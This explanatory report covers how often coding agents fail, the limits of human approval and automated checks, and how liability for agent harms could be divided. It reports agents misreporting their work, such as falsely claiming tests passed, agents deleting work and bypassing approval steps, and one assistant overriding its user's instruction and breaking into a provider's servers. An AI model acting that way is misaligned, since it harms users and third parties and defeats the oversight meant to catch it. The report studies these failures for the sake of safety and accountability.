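### How often do coding agents go wrong?

The best available data on how often coding agents fail comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find every episode in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and had people check samples of the results.

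The model identified 16,118 such episodes, or about four for every five sessions. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by falsely claiming that a test had passed. An episode could fall into several categories. In about 90%, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust, and 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

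Eleven cases amount to roughly one per 1,900 sessions. A developer who ran five sessions every working day would have one about every year and a half. This estimate is rough because there were so few cases and because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between about one in 1,000 and one in 3,700. The developers had also chosen to make their logs public, so they may not be typical.

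The count excludes failures that developers missed or fixed without complaining. This also affects one of the study's main findings, that 91% of the fixes visible in the logs came only after the developer complained. Because an episode counted only if the developer complained, the study could not show how often agents correct themselves before anyone objects. It does show that developers did a lot of the correcting.

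Objections per message became less frequent over the period, but a growing share were about agents disobeying instructions or misreporting their work, and a smaller share were about faulty code. This shift makes oversight harder, because a supervisor can test code more easily than check every claim an agent makes about its own work. When agents that developers ran from the command line, often with broader tasks, caused damage, 8% of cases affected systems outside the project, compared with 2% for agents inside a code editor.

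### How much do people let agents do alone?

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of these runs lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

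The study found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which is fairly reassuring. The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring, because these users were mostly steering the work rather than watching for danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also supervised the most complex tasks least, though these are the hardest to check. Among tool calls by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on the most complex.

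Users have since let agents do more without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests for commands or told the software to stop asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic stopped asking for permission by default on most of its subscription plans, and an automated check now reviews each action instead. The February figures describe the product before that change.

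### More code and less review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main code.

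Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase in pull requests to each developer's use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so they could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

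This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a weak measure because they happen only when somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Some defects may therefore have gone unnoticed, and neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain.

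Reviews are getting thinner elsewhere too. In the data behind *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers wrote only about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both AI-written and other changes. A company that counted only how many changes had a named reviewer would miss this decline.

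### Is a human approver a real safeguard?

Human approval is weaker than it looks, partly because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

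The second is approval fatigue, in which people who see one harmless request after another start approving them without reading. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, which could mean that they are careless or that the requests are fine. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they clearly read some things.

Anthropic tested whether people reviewing an AI agent's permission requests would catch a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

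Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required all those interruptions.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since users get more done when the product interrupts them less. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence used experts doing tasks from their own field. When studies did find a bias in such experts, it was much weaker, while many of the strongest results came from online workers paid to finish tasks quickly.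 An engineer protecting her own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Results from real use are not very encouraging either. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rates in ordinary use would be much lower, since these sessions already looked suspicious. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

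#### Checking finished work

Reviewing a finished result may be easier than judging commands one at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

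Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so their stated confidence would not have identified the bad reviews. Time spent was a better sign: participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginner programmers caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

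Seeing an agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after one where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but a few good results may quickly make people less careful again. Feedback may help. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of defects they caught rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the increase.

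Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight also gets worse over the years. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able that person is to take over on the rare occasions when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. These remedies sound sensible, but they take some of the time that companies hope agents will save.

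### The moral crumple zone

If approvers miss most dangerous actions, they can still be blamed for approving them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system's failure takes the blame, even though they had little control over the system. This protects the system and the companies behind it.

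One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand with confusing information. Much of the public discussion centred on the serious mistakes they made. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had given them very little practice for such a situation.

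A developer who has to approve hundreds of commands is in a similar position. If one of those commands wipes a database, the developer is on record as having approved it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that guidelines and product notices repeatedly instruct users to check an agent's work, but the products give them few ways to do it well.

The three failures only partly fit Elish's idea. Replit apologised, OpenAI admitted a mistake and Railway changed its system, so the users did not take all the blame. The users also had some control. PocketOS had kept a powerful key where its agent could read it, a mistake a careful firm can avoid. It would be harder to blame one of Anthropic's testers, because 910 of the 1,053 made the same mistake. When most competent people fail at a task, the task's design is probably at fault, and an organisation that relies on their approval should have to explain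 why it expected them to succeed.

### Oversight graded by risk

The usual response is to ask people for approval less often. Under graded oversight, an agent takes routine, reversible steps by itself, software checks or blocks riskier ones, and a person approves only what would be hard or impossible to undo. Dayos's three tiers of IT requests are one example.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards, one that refers five of an agent's actions to a human reviewer each day and one that refers five hundred. Every routine request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one, so the second guard is not necessarily safer, though most people think it is.

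Anthropic's figures give a rough sense of the effect. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, five of them dangerous. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 and stops 5% of the dangerous ones will catch 0.25 on average. If software picks out 20 actions for review, including four of the five dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who stops 17% of those four will catch 0.68 on average. That is nearly three times as many, even though the software missed one. But on average, more than four of the five dangerous actions still go ahead. Sending reviewers fewer requests helps, but firm limits on what the agent can do are still necessary.

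*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check on Amazon's agent platform. In one, the user confirms an action. In the other, the agent hands control to a person, who can change the details before it continues. Claude Code has an automated check that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Even after improvements, the check missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in a test by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

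Someone has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes, and this is difficult. The PocketOS agent was supposedly fixing a problem in a test environment. A rule that allowed deletions there but required approval for live data would have worked only if the software checked what the volume contained. Approving the agent's plan at the start would not have helped, because the deletion was not part of the original job. A cloud provider knows that deleting a volume is serious whatever the reason, so it is better placed to enforce a delay than the agent is to ask for permission.

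### Can people keep up?

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when necessary. The evidence on fatigue supports not requiring approval for every action. But whether people can intervene depends on how fast the harm happens. A developer may well notice an agent spending an hour on the wrong feature, but nobody could have interrupted a nine-second deletion. Safeguards against actions that fast have to be in place beforehand.

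Waiting for approval wastes more time as agents work for longer. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. An agent that stops at 1 a.m. to ask a question may get nothing more done until then, just as Alice's assistant would have missed the class if it had waited for her to wake up. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests. Companies will be tempted to classify more and more actions as routine to avoid these delays.

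Even a strict definition of "irreversible" can produce too many approval requests. Anthropic classed 0.8% of its customers' tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have about 80 to approve, which a few people could manage by taking turns. At 100,000 calls it would have about 800, and one person reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have about 36 seconds for each. Making more actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, would be better than hiring more reviewers because fewer actions would need approval.

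## How can responsibility be divided among developers, deployers and operators?

When an agent does harm and nobody stops it in time, several people and organisations have usually contributed. In the PocketOS case, they included the model developer, the maker of the coding agent, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself. Responsibility can be lost because so many parties contributed, or because none of them had enough control over what the agent did. Several sensible rules for dividing it often produce different shares, and none fully settles who should pay when everyone took care.

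### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She called one cause the problem of many hands. Companies and large teams write most software, so a harmful fault often results from several people's decisions, and each of them can blame the others. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Its designers had replaced the mechanical safety locks on earlier models with software, the software contained errors, and the manufacturer was slow to accept reports of injuries.

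Agents involve even more parties. IMDA's working group listed eight kinds of actor that build, run or use an agent, including separate companies that supply and operate the software coordinating its steps. The group distinguished two difficulties in assigning blame. A court often won't know all the facts, because finding them out would cost too much or because companies treat the details as trade secrets. Even with all the facts, it might not know how to divide the blame.

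Nissenbaum's other three barriers were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while refusing liability for it. In Alice's case, Company Y raises all three in its terms of use by warning customers that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and stating that users remain responsible for what it does.

### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to work out who was at fault. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine can learn, perhaps nobody was. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. A manufacturer normally hands control to the user by explaining how the product behaves. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault because everyone knows how candles work, but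 the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

It can be hard to hold either the operator or the programmer responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns which terrain it can cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle chose its route using images it had collected after landing. A robot pet might learn to gallop because it saves battery power, and knock over a child. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not predict or control, and unrealistic to give up such machines.

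Most current agents differ from his examples in that the underlying model does not keep learning while in use. But its behaviour still comes from training rather than written rules, and agents meet situations that nobody tested. IMDA's group heard about a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

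#### Is there really a gap?

Critics reply that a person did make the decision that matters, which was to put an unpredictable machine to work. A machine has only the freedom someone gives it, and that person takes on responsibility for the results. Some members of IMDA's group made a similar point about design. An agent can use a web browser, for example, only because someone chose to give it one. Matthias himself conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift if its manual did not properly describe the dangers.

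The critics are right that somebody has to explain the decision to sell the assistant. A court can ask Company Y why it sold an assistant that could break into servers, and it is not enough to answer that nobody told the assistant to break in. The critics' argument about blame is weaker, because accepting a small risk is different from choosing the harm. A careful driver knows that she might hit someone, but if she does, we do not judge her as if she had done it on purpose.

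The argument also does not show how to divide the responsibility. The model developer, Company Y and Alice all chose to rely on an unpredictable system, so if accepting that risk is enough to make someone responsible, all three are. However, people who are harmed can be compensated before blame is settled. Matthias pointed out that societies already spread the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

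### Four rules for dividing responsibility

IMDA's group thought responsibility should generally follow each party's control, access to information and closeness to the user. For losses nobody could foresee, it also suggested considering who benefits and who has insurance. These ideas give four rules, each requiring something different of the parties.

| Rule | Model developer | System provider | Deployer | Operator |
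|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control:** answer for what you could change | Training and built-in safeguards | Tools, default permissions and approval features | Choice of task, data access and supervision | Instructions, approvals and monitoring |
| **Knowledge:** answer for what you knew or should have found out | Test the model and disclose its weaknesses | Test the finished agent and pass on warnings | Study the risks of its own use | Follow clear warnings and report odd behaviour |
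| **Benefit:** bear losses in line with gains | A share based on income from the model | A share based on sales of the agent | A share based on revenue or savings | Little for an employee, more for someone using the agent for profit |
| **Prevention or insurance:** bear the losses you can most cheaply avoid or cover | Fix faults that affect every agent using the model | Enforce limits in software and insure the product | Restrict access and insure the business | Respond to alerts, but seldom insure |

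Control is the most intuitive basis for dividing responsibility, and it fits Matthias's principle. But autonomy reduces everyone's control, so the rule gives the least guidance about the most autonomous agents, where it is most needed. A company can also reduce its responsibility under this rule by giving up control. For example, a developer that publishes its model for download can't cut off a dangerous customer, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers. The rule therefore has to cover the decision to give up control as well as the control a company keeps.

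IMDA's group disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some members would limit their duties to general risks, such as false statements or vulnerability to malicious prompts, because nobody can anticipate every use of a model. Others replied that developers have the most control over how the model behaves and should do more to protect everyone who relies on it. The group noted that developers may gain even more control with the most advanced agents.

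A rule that held companies responsible for problems they knew about, or would have found with reasonable care, would encourage them to test their agents and share the results. If the rule covered only what they actually knew, they could avoid responsibility by not testing. Companies can also use disclosure to pass on risk. A deployer can act on a warning that a model often skips approval steps when the approver is unavailable, but not on a warning that agents are unpredictable. The group worried that if every company relied on disclaimers, users would bear all the risk.

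Those who profit from a risk should not leave others to pay for it, so dividing losses by benefit seems fair, but profits are a poor guide to who can fix the problem. Suppose Alice pays Y $20 a month and Y pays $8 of that to the model developer. Splitting the loss by revenue would make Y bear 60% and the developer 40%, even if the only fault was in Y's access controls. A volunteer who gave away a dangerous agent would bear none of the loss.

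The fourth rule is forward-looking and places the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, failing that, on whoever can spread its cost through insurance. But the party best able to prevent a loss may not be able to pay for it, and sometimes the victim can take the cheapest precaution. Z might have been able to block all AI agents from its service at little cost, but it would seem unfair to make Z pay for being broken into.

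Contracts can override all four rules. A large supplier can often make a small deployer or a consumer accept the risk, regardless of how much control or knowledge they have. Such a contract generally cannot bind third parties, so it does not determine what they are owed.

A single rule may not suit every case. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing liability according to how the user and the agent interacted, and distinguishes using an agent purely as a tool, planning with it, and "autonomous drift". Existing rules on defective products and inadequate warnings would still cover the use of an agent as a tool. Alice's case looks more like drift, because she asked only for a class booking and had no part in the plan to break into Z.

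### Alice's case, actor by actor

IMDA's group examined what each party in Alice's case controlled and what it could reasonably have done to prevent the midnight break-in at cloud provider Z.

The model developer controlled the training, the safety tests and the safeguards built into the model. It could have trained the model to follow users' instructions and to refuse illegal or harmful actions. It could also have told Y about any remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. But it knew little about how Y's customers would use the finished assistant.

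The tool provider's browser software worked properly and carried out each click the model requested. The group thought the provider's responsibility might depend on how the break-in happened. If the agent used a website known to be harmful, the provider could have blocked that site, but if the agent guessed a password on Z's normal login page, each click would have looked ordinary.

Company Y probably had the most opportunities to prevent the break-in. It chose the model and tools, wrote the agent's standing instructions and designed its access controls. It could have tested whether the agent obeyed users and avoided illegal actions, and added safeguards if the results were poor. It could also have given Alice an approval feature that the software enforced. Its general disclaimer did not make these measures unnecessary.

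Alice controlled her instructions, the data she shared and whether she watched the agent work. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and by that standard her payment limit and her instruction to ask first were sensible precautions. She could have stayed up to watch, but an assistant that needs constant supervision is not very useful. If the model's reasoning text reflects what happened, the agent considered her rule and then overrode it, so better wording might not have helped.

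Z controlled its own security, which met industry standards, and its service agreement allowed the maintenance that made Alice's document unavailable. Z might have kept agents out with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Whether it should have done so depends partly on whether it knew customers were using agents and whether it wanted them to. The group expected the answer could change as agents become more common. If Z's security had been poor, it might have recovered less for its own losses and owed compensation to the people whose files leaked.

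Those people controlled only where they stored their documents.

#### How careful people can still cause a loss

The break-in could have happened even if every party took reasonable care. Suppose the assistant attempts something like this once in 100,000 tasks, and Y tests it on 3,000 realistic tasks before release. There is about a 97% chance that testing would reveal no such attempts (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). If customers then give the assistant a million tasks a month, it would make about ten such attempts a month.

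Y could reasonably have been surprised by its agent's first failure. The next nine would be much harder to excuse, because by then Y could have restricted or withdrawn the agent. How much care is reasonable therefore depends on what a company has already learned from its agent's failures and how quickly it acts.

### Who should bear a loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented?

IMDA's group did not agree on an answer. One possibility is to let Z and the owners of the leaked files bear their own losses. Another is strict liability, which requires compensation even if nobody was careless.

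Members who saw benefits in strict liability argued that victims should not have to work out whether the model, the product or the prompt had failed. Parties such as the model developer, system provider and deployer could share liability from the start, and victims could claim from any of them. Alternatively, the law could make one party pay first and let it recover money from the others later. These members also thought that clear liability would encourage companies to build better safeguards and limit what their agents can do.

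Other members worried that firms would avoid some markets if they faced open-ended claims, since an agent's mistakes can spread in ways that are hard to predict. Users might become careless if somebody else always paid. Companies that had invested in testing would be treated the same as those that had not. The counterargument was that careful companies still chose to release or use a technology they knew was unpredictable.

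The group discussed several compromises. Lawmakers could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, cap the amount, or limit how far along a chain of events it reaches. In Alice's case, if the law covered only the first party an agent harmed, Z might recover its losses while the people whose data leaked from Z's servers got nothing. Another compromise would still require proof of fault but presume certain facts in the victim's favour, leaving the company to disprove them.

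The group included people from the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Meta, and IMDA named no consumer organisation among the members. The group's discussion is therefore more useful for learning what the arguments are than for judging how much support each has.

Under all four rules, it is hard to justify leaving the loss with the owners of the leaked files, who had no control over the agent, did not know about it, did not benefit from it and had little chance to protect themselves. Company Y is the strongest candidate to pay first because it designed the assistant, sold it to the public and could include the cost of insurance in its price. It could then seek a contribution from the model developer if a weakness in the model partly caused the leak. But Y might be a small company without insurance or much money, which is a good reason to let victims claim from more than one party.

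### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Company Y and Alice are at least easy to find. At Harvard, the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph have proposed a framework that also covers agents with nobody to sue. Weinstock explains it in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", which mainly means whether a person or organisation is responsible for them.

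| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an airline chatbot that offers a discount by mistake | Fox: an agent that spreads false rumours about someone who rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea of separate rules for each class of animal to medieval England, where people regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves. The modern equivalent would set different rules for each class of AI agent. Owners of "Pomeranians" would fix their agents' mistakes and compensate the people affected, while "pit bulls" would face closer regulation. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital "collar" identifying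 its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. For "wolves", Weinstock suggests considering a form of incorporation, similar to the A-corp, that would let people sue the AI system itself.

Nichols had already used dogs as a model for AI liability in the *William & Mary Business Law Review*, and Weinstock accepts that some people find the comparison strained. A more serious objection is that wolves may not exist, because someone built or launched every agent and should be responsible for any agents it creates. Weinstock replies that there could be thousands of layers of agents, with no way to connect a particular harm to a person. He also expects some agents to keep running after everyone has forgotten them, like stray dogs.

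These are mostly problems of tracing an owner, which a collar would help with. The framework is less useful once the owner is known, because it does not divide the loss among several parties. A dog usually has one keeper, but Alice's assistant had a developer, a provider and a user. An agent can also change category. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so Alice's assistant moved closer to the pit bull category when she gave it her card details.

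An owner can also lose control of an agent while still owning it, and may still have to answer for it. Farrar describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a version of the wolf scenario, yet those agents belonged to a well-known company.

### Drawing a map of who contributed

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method that courts could use to divide responsibility after an agent has caused harm. The method treats the agent's design and records as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the agent as a legal person.

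A court would first examine the goal that the agent's designers built into it as evidence of what they intended, the risks it could predict as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The court would then draw a graph with a node for each person, company and agent, and an arrow for each way in which one influenced another. It would label each arrow with a description of the influence and use this evidence to give it a weight, such as light, moderate or heavy.

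Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this with a hypothetical agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents, called ScraperBots, that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The graph has arrows from the developer and the user to CreatorBot, and from CreatorBot to a ScraperBot.

Suppose internal documents show that the developer designed CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible and gave legal compliance a lower priority. Its logs contain warnings of probable copyright infringement, followed by a decision to proceed. The only safeguard is a list of known pirate sites, which is easy to get around. This evidence makes the developer's arrow heavy. The user's arrow is light if the user made an ordinary request and could not see the ScraperBots, but it is also heavy if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.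 The arrow between the two agents shows how the developer's and the user's choices led to the copying, and carries no blame of its own.

The method can also direct attention to a design decision when there is no operator to question. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in October 2023, after another car had thrown her into its path. The software misclassified the collision, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The robotaxi had no driver, but people at Cruise had decided what it should do after a crash.

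The weights are the method's main weakness, because they look more precise than they are. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a judge or jury would have to set them using documents, expert evidence and argument. Two courts could draw the same graph and reach different conclusions. Courts using the method would still have to state which links they considered important, which would make their reasoning easier to challenge.

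The evidence may also be hard to get or interpret. The CreatorBot example depends on internal reports and unusually revealing logs, which many victims could not afford to pursue. If such logs regularly helped claimants, some companies might stop recording warnings. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks reflected in its training data. Taken too far, this argument would make almost every harm foreseeable, because data drawn from much of the internet describes nearly every crime. They leave it to the courts to decide how far the argument extends.

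Mukherjee and Chang's own earlier work raises a deeper objection, that human and machine contributions can be impossible to separate. The graph partly avoids this problem because it shows how culpable each person's choices were, rather than exactly how much of the result each person caused. But if everyone in Alice's case took reasonable care, all the human arrows would be light, indicating that nobody deserved much blame, and somebody would still have to decide who pays.

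### Who is responsible inside a company?

Naming a company as responsible does not identify which people in it should have acted, and at a large AI developer many people share the work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. Measure 8.1 requires companies that sign the code to divide responsibility for large-scale risks from their models into four roles.

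| Role | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages the risks | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, with specific duties passed to managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks, checking the work and carrying out risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
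| Assurance | Telling the board or an independent body whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research, product development or other core business activities that may create risks. Otherwise, the person checking whether a model is safe to release might also be under pressure to release it on time. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member instead of a committee. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

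If Company Y adopted the same structure, its head of product would be responsible for the risk that the assistant breaks into other systems. A risk officer outside the product team would check the tests, an auditor would examine whether those checks worked, and a board committee would supervise all three. After the break-in, each would have to explain a different decision. The head of product could not say that safety was the risk officer's job, because the person who runs the business is also responsible for its risks.

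However, Y would have to do this by choice, because the code is voluntary and covers only developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company that complies with the code is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the EU AI Act. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

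Companies may also find Measure 8.1 hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies it as the part of the code's rules on internal responsibility that most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist. Companies must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that describes how they have allocated these responsibilities. They have to publish only a summary of it, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so someone harmed by an agent may never learn who inside the company was responsible for preventing the harm.

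## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

Someone harmed by an AI agent can usually find a person or company to sue, but also needs a legal basis for the claim, mainly contract, negligence, product liability or agency law. Most members of IMDA's working group thought existing law, such as contract and negligence, could deal with many cases, although the complexity of agents would make claims slow and expensive to prove. Victims have the least protection when they lose only money, or when an agent does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

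### Contract

Someone suing for breach of contract must show that the other party broke a binding promise and that this caused a loss, but usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a supplier guarantees that its agent will never pay more than $1,000 without approval, and the agent pays $5,000 without it, the supplier has broken its promise however carefully it tested the software.

Such a promise is hard to get from a large supplier. Companies of similar size can negotiate. In IMDA's example, a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week could insist on a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Consumers can rarely negotiate, so they depend on laws that limit disclaimers. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, for instance, stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and allows other exclusions of liability for negligence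 only if they are reasonable.

A contract ordinarily binds and protects only the people who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. The strangers whose documents leaked in Alice's case could not enforce any promise Company Y had made to her, so they would need another basis for a claim.

### Negligence

Strangers harmed by an agent often sue in negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than it should have, and caused their loss as a result. The loss must also not be too remote, which mainly means it must be of a kind the defendant could have foreseen.

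Even establishing a duty of care can be difficult. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, and whether there are policy reasons against imposing a duty. Company Y had no relationship with the owners of the leaked files. IMDA's group worried that a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. But some members thought a duty could exist if courts found a sensible limit for it, because companies release agents for use on a huge scale and people expect those companies to keep fixing weaknesses.

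It is also hard to say how much care is enough. The more autonomy a developer gives an agent, the fewer of its decisions the developer specifies. A claimant can nearly always point to another rule the developer could have written, but that does not prove a reasonable developer would have written it.

Many courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, those without any injury or property damage. They fear that one mistake could lead to claims from an unlimited number of people. English courts and most American ones generally require a special relationship, such as between an adviser and a client. Singapore's courts use a single test for every kind of loss, so claimants there have a somewhat better chance.

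#### What did the defendant have to foresee?

A company that could not have foreseen what its agent did may still be liable, because the law generally requires it to foresee only the type of harm, not how it would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from the lamps were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

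IMDA's group applied the same reasoning to a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company running it may not have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses, perhaps through bad trades. On this view, the company would not escape liability just because the agent caused the losses in an unexpected way.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. "Financial loss" is a foreseeable result of almost any agent with access to money, while "financial loss from identity theft after a break-in" is a much less foreseeable result of booking a class. Some members of the group considered the break-in in Alice's case an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant, which might make the losses too remote. That argument will weaken as similar incidents accumulate. *'You don't want rogue agents'*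 (Hong, 2026) reports that agents had already gained unauthorised access to a public Medicare statistics service, among other systems.

#### Did the carelessness cause the loss?

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. An agent's behaviour depends on the model's training, the provider's design and the user's instructions, so it can be hard to tell which of them caused the loss. An expert with enough time, money and access can inspect ordinary program code for errors, but nobody can say exactly how much training data a model should have had, or easily check that all of it was correctly labelled. Some members of IMDA's group thought this made it almost impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult technical evidence.

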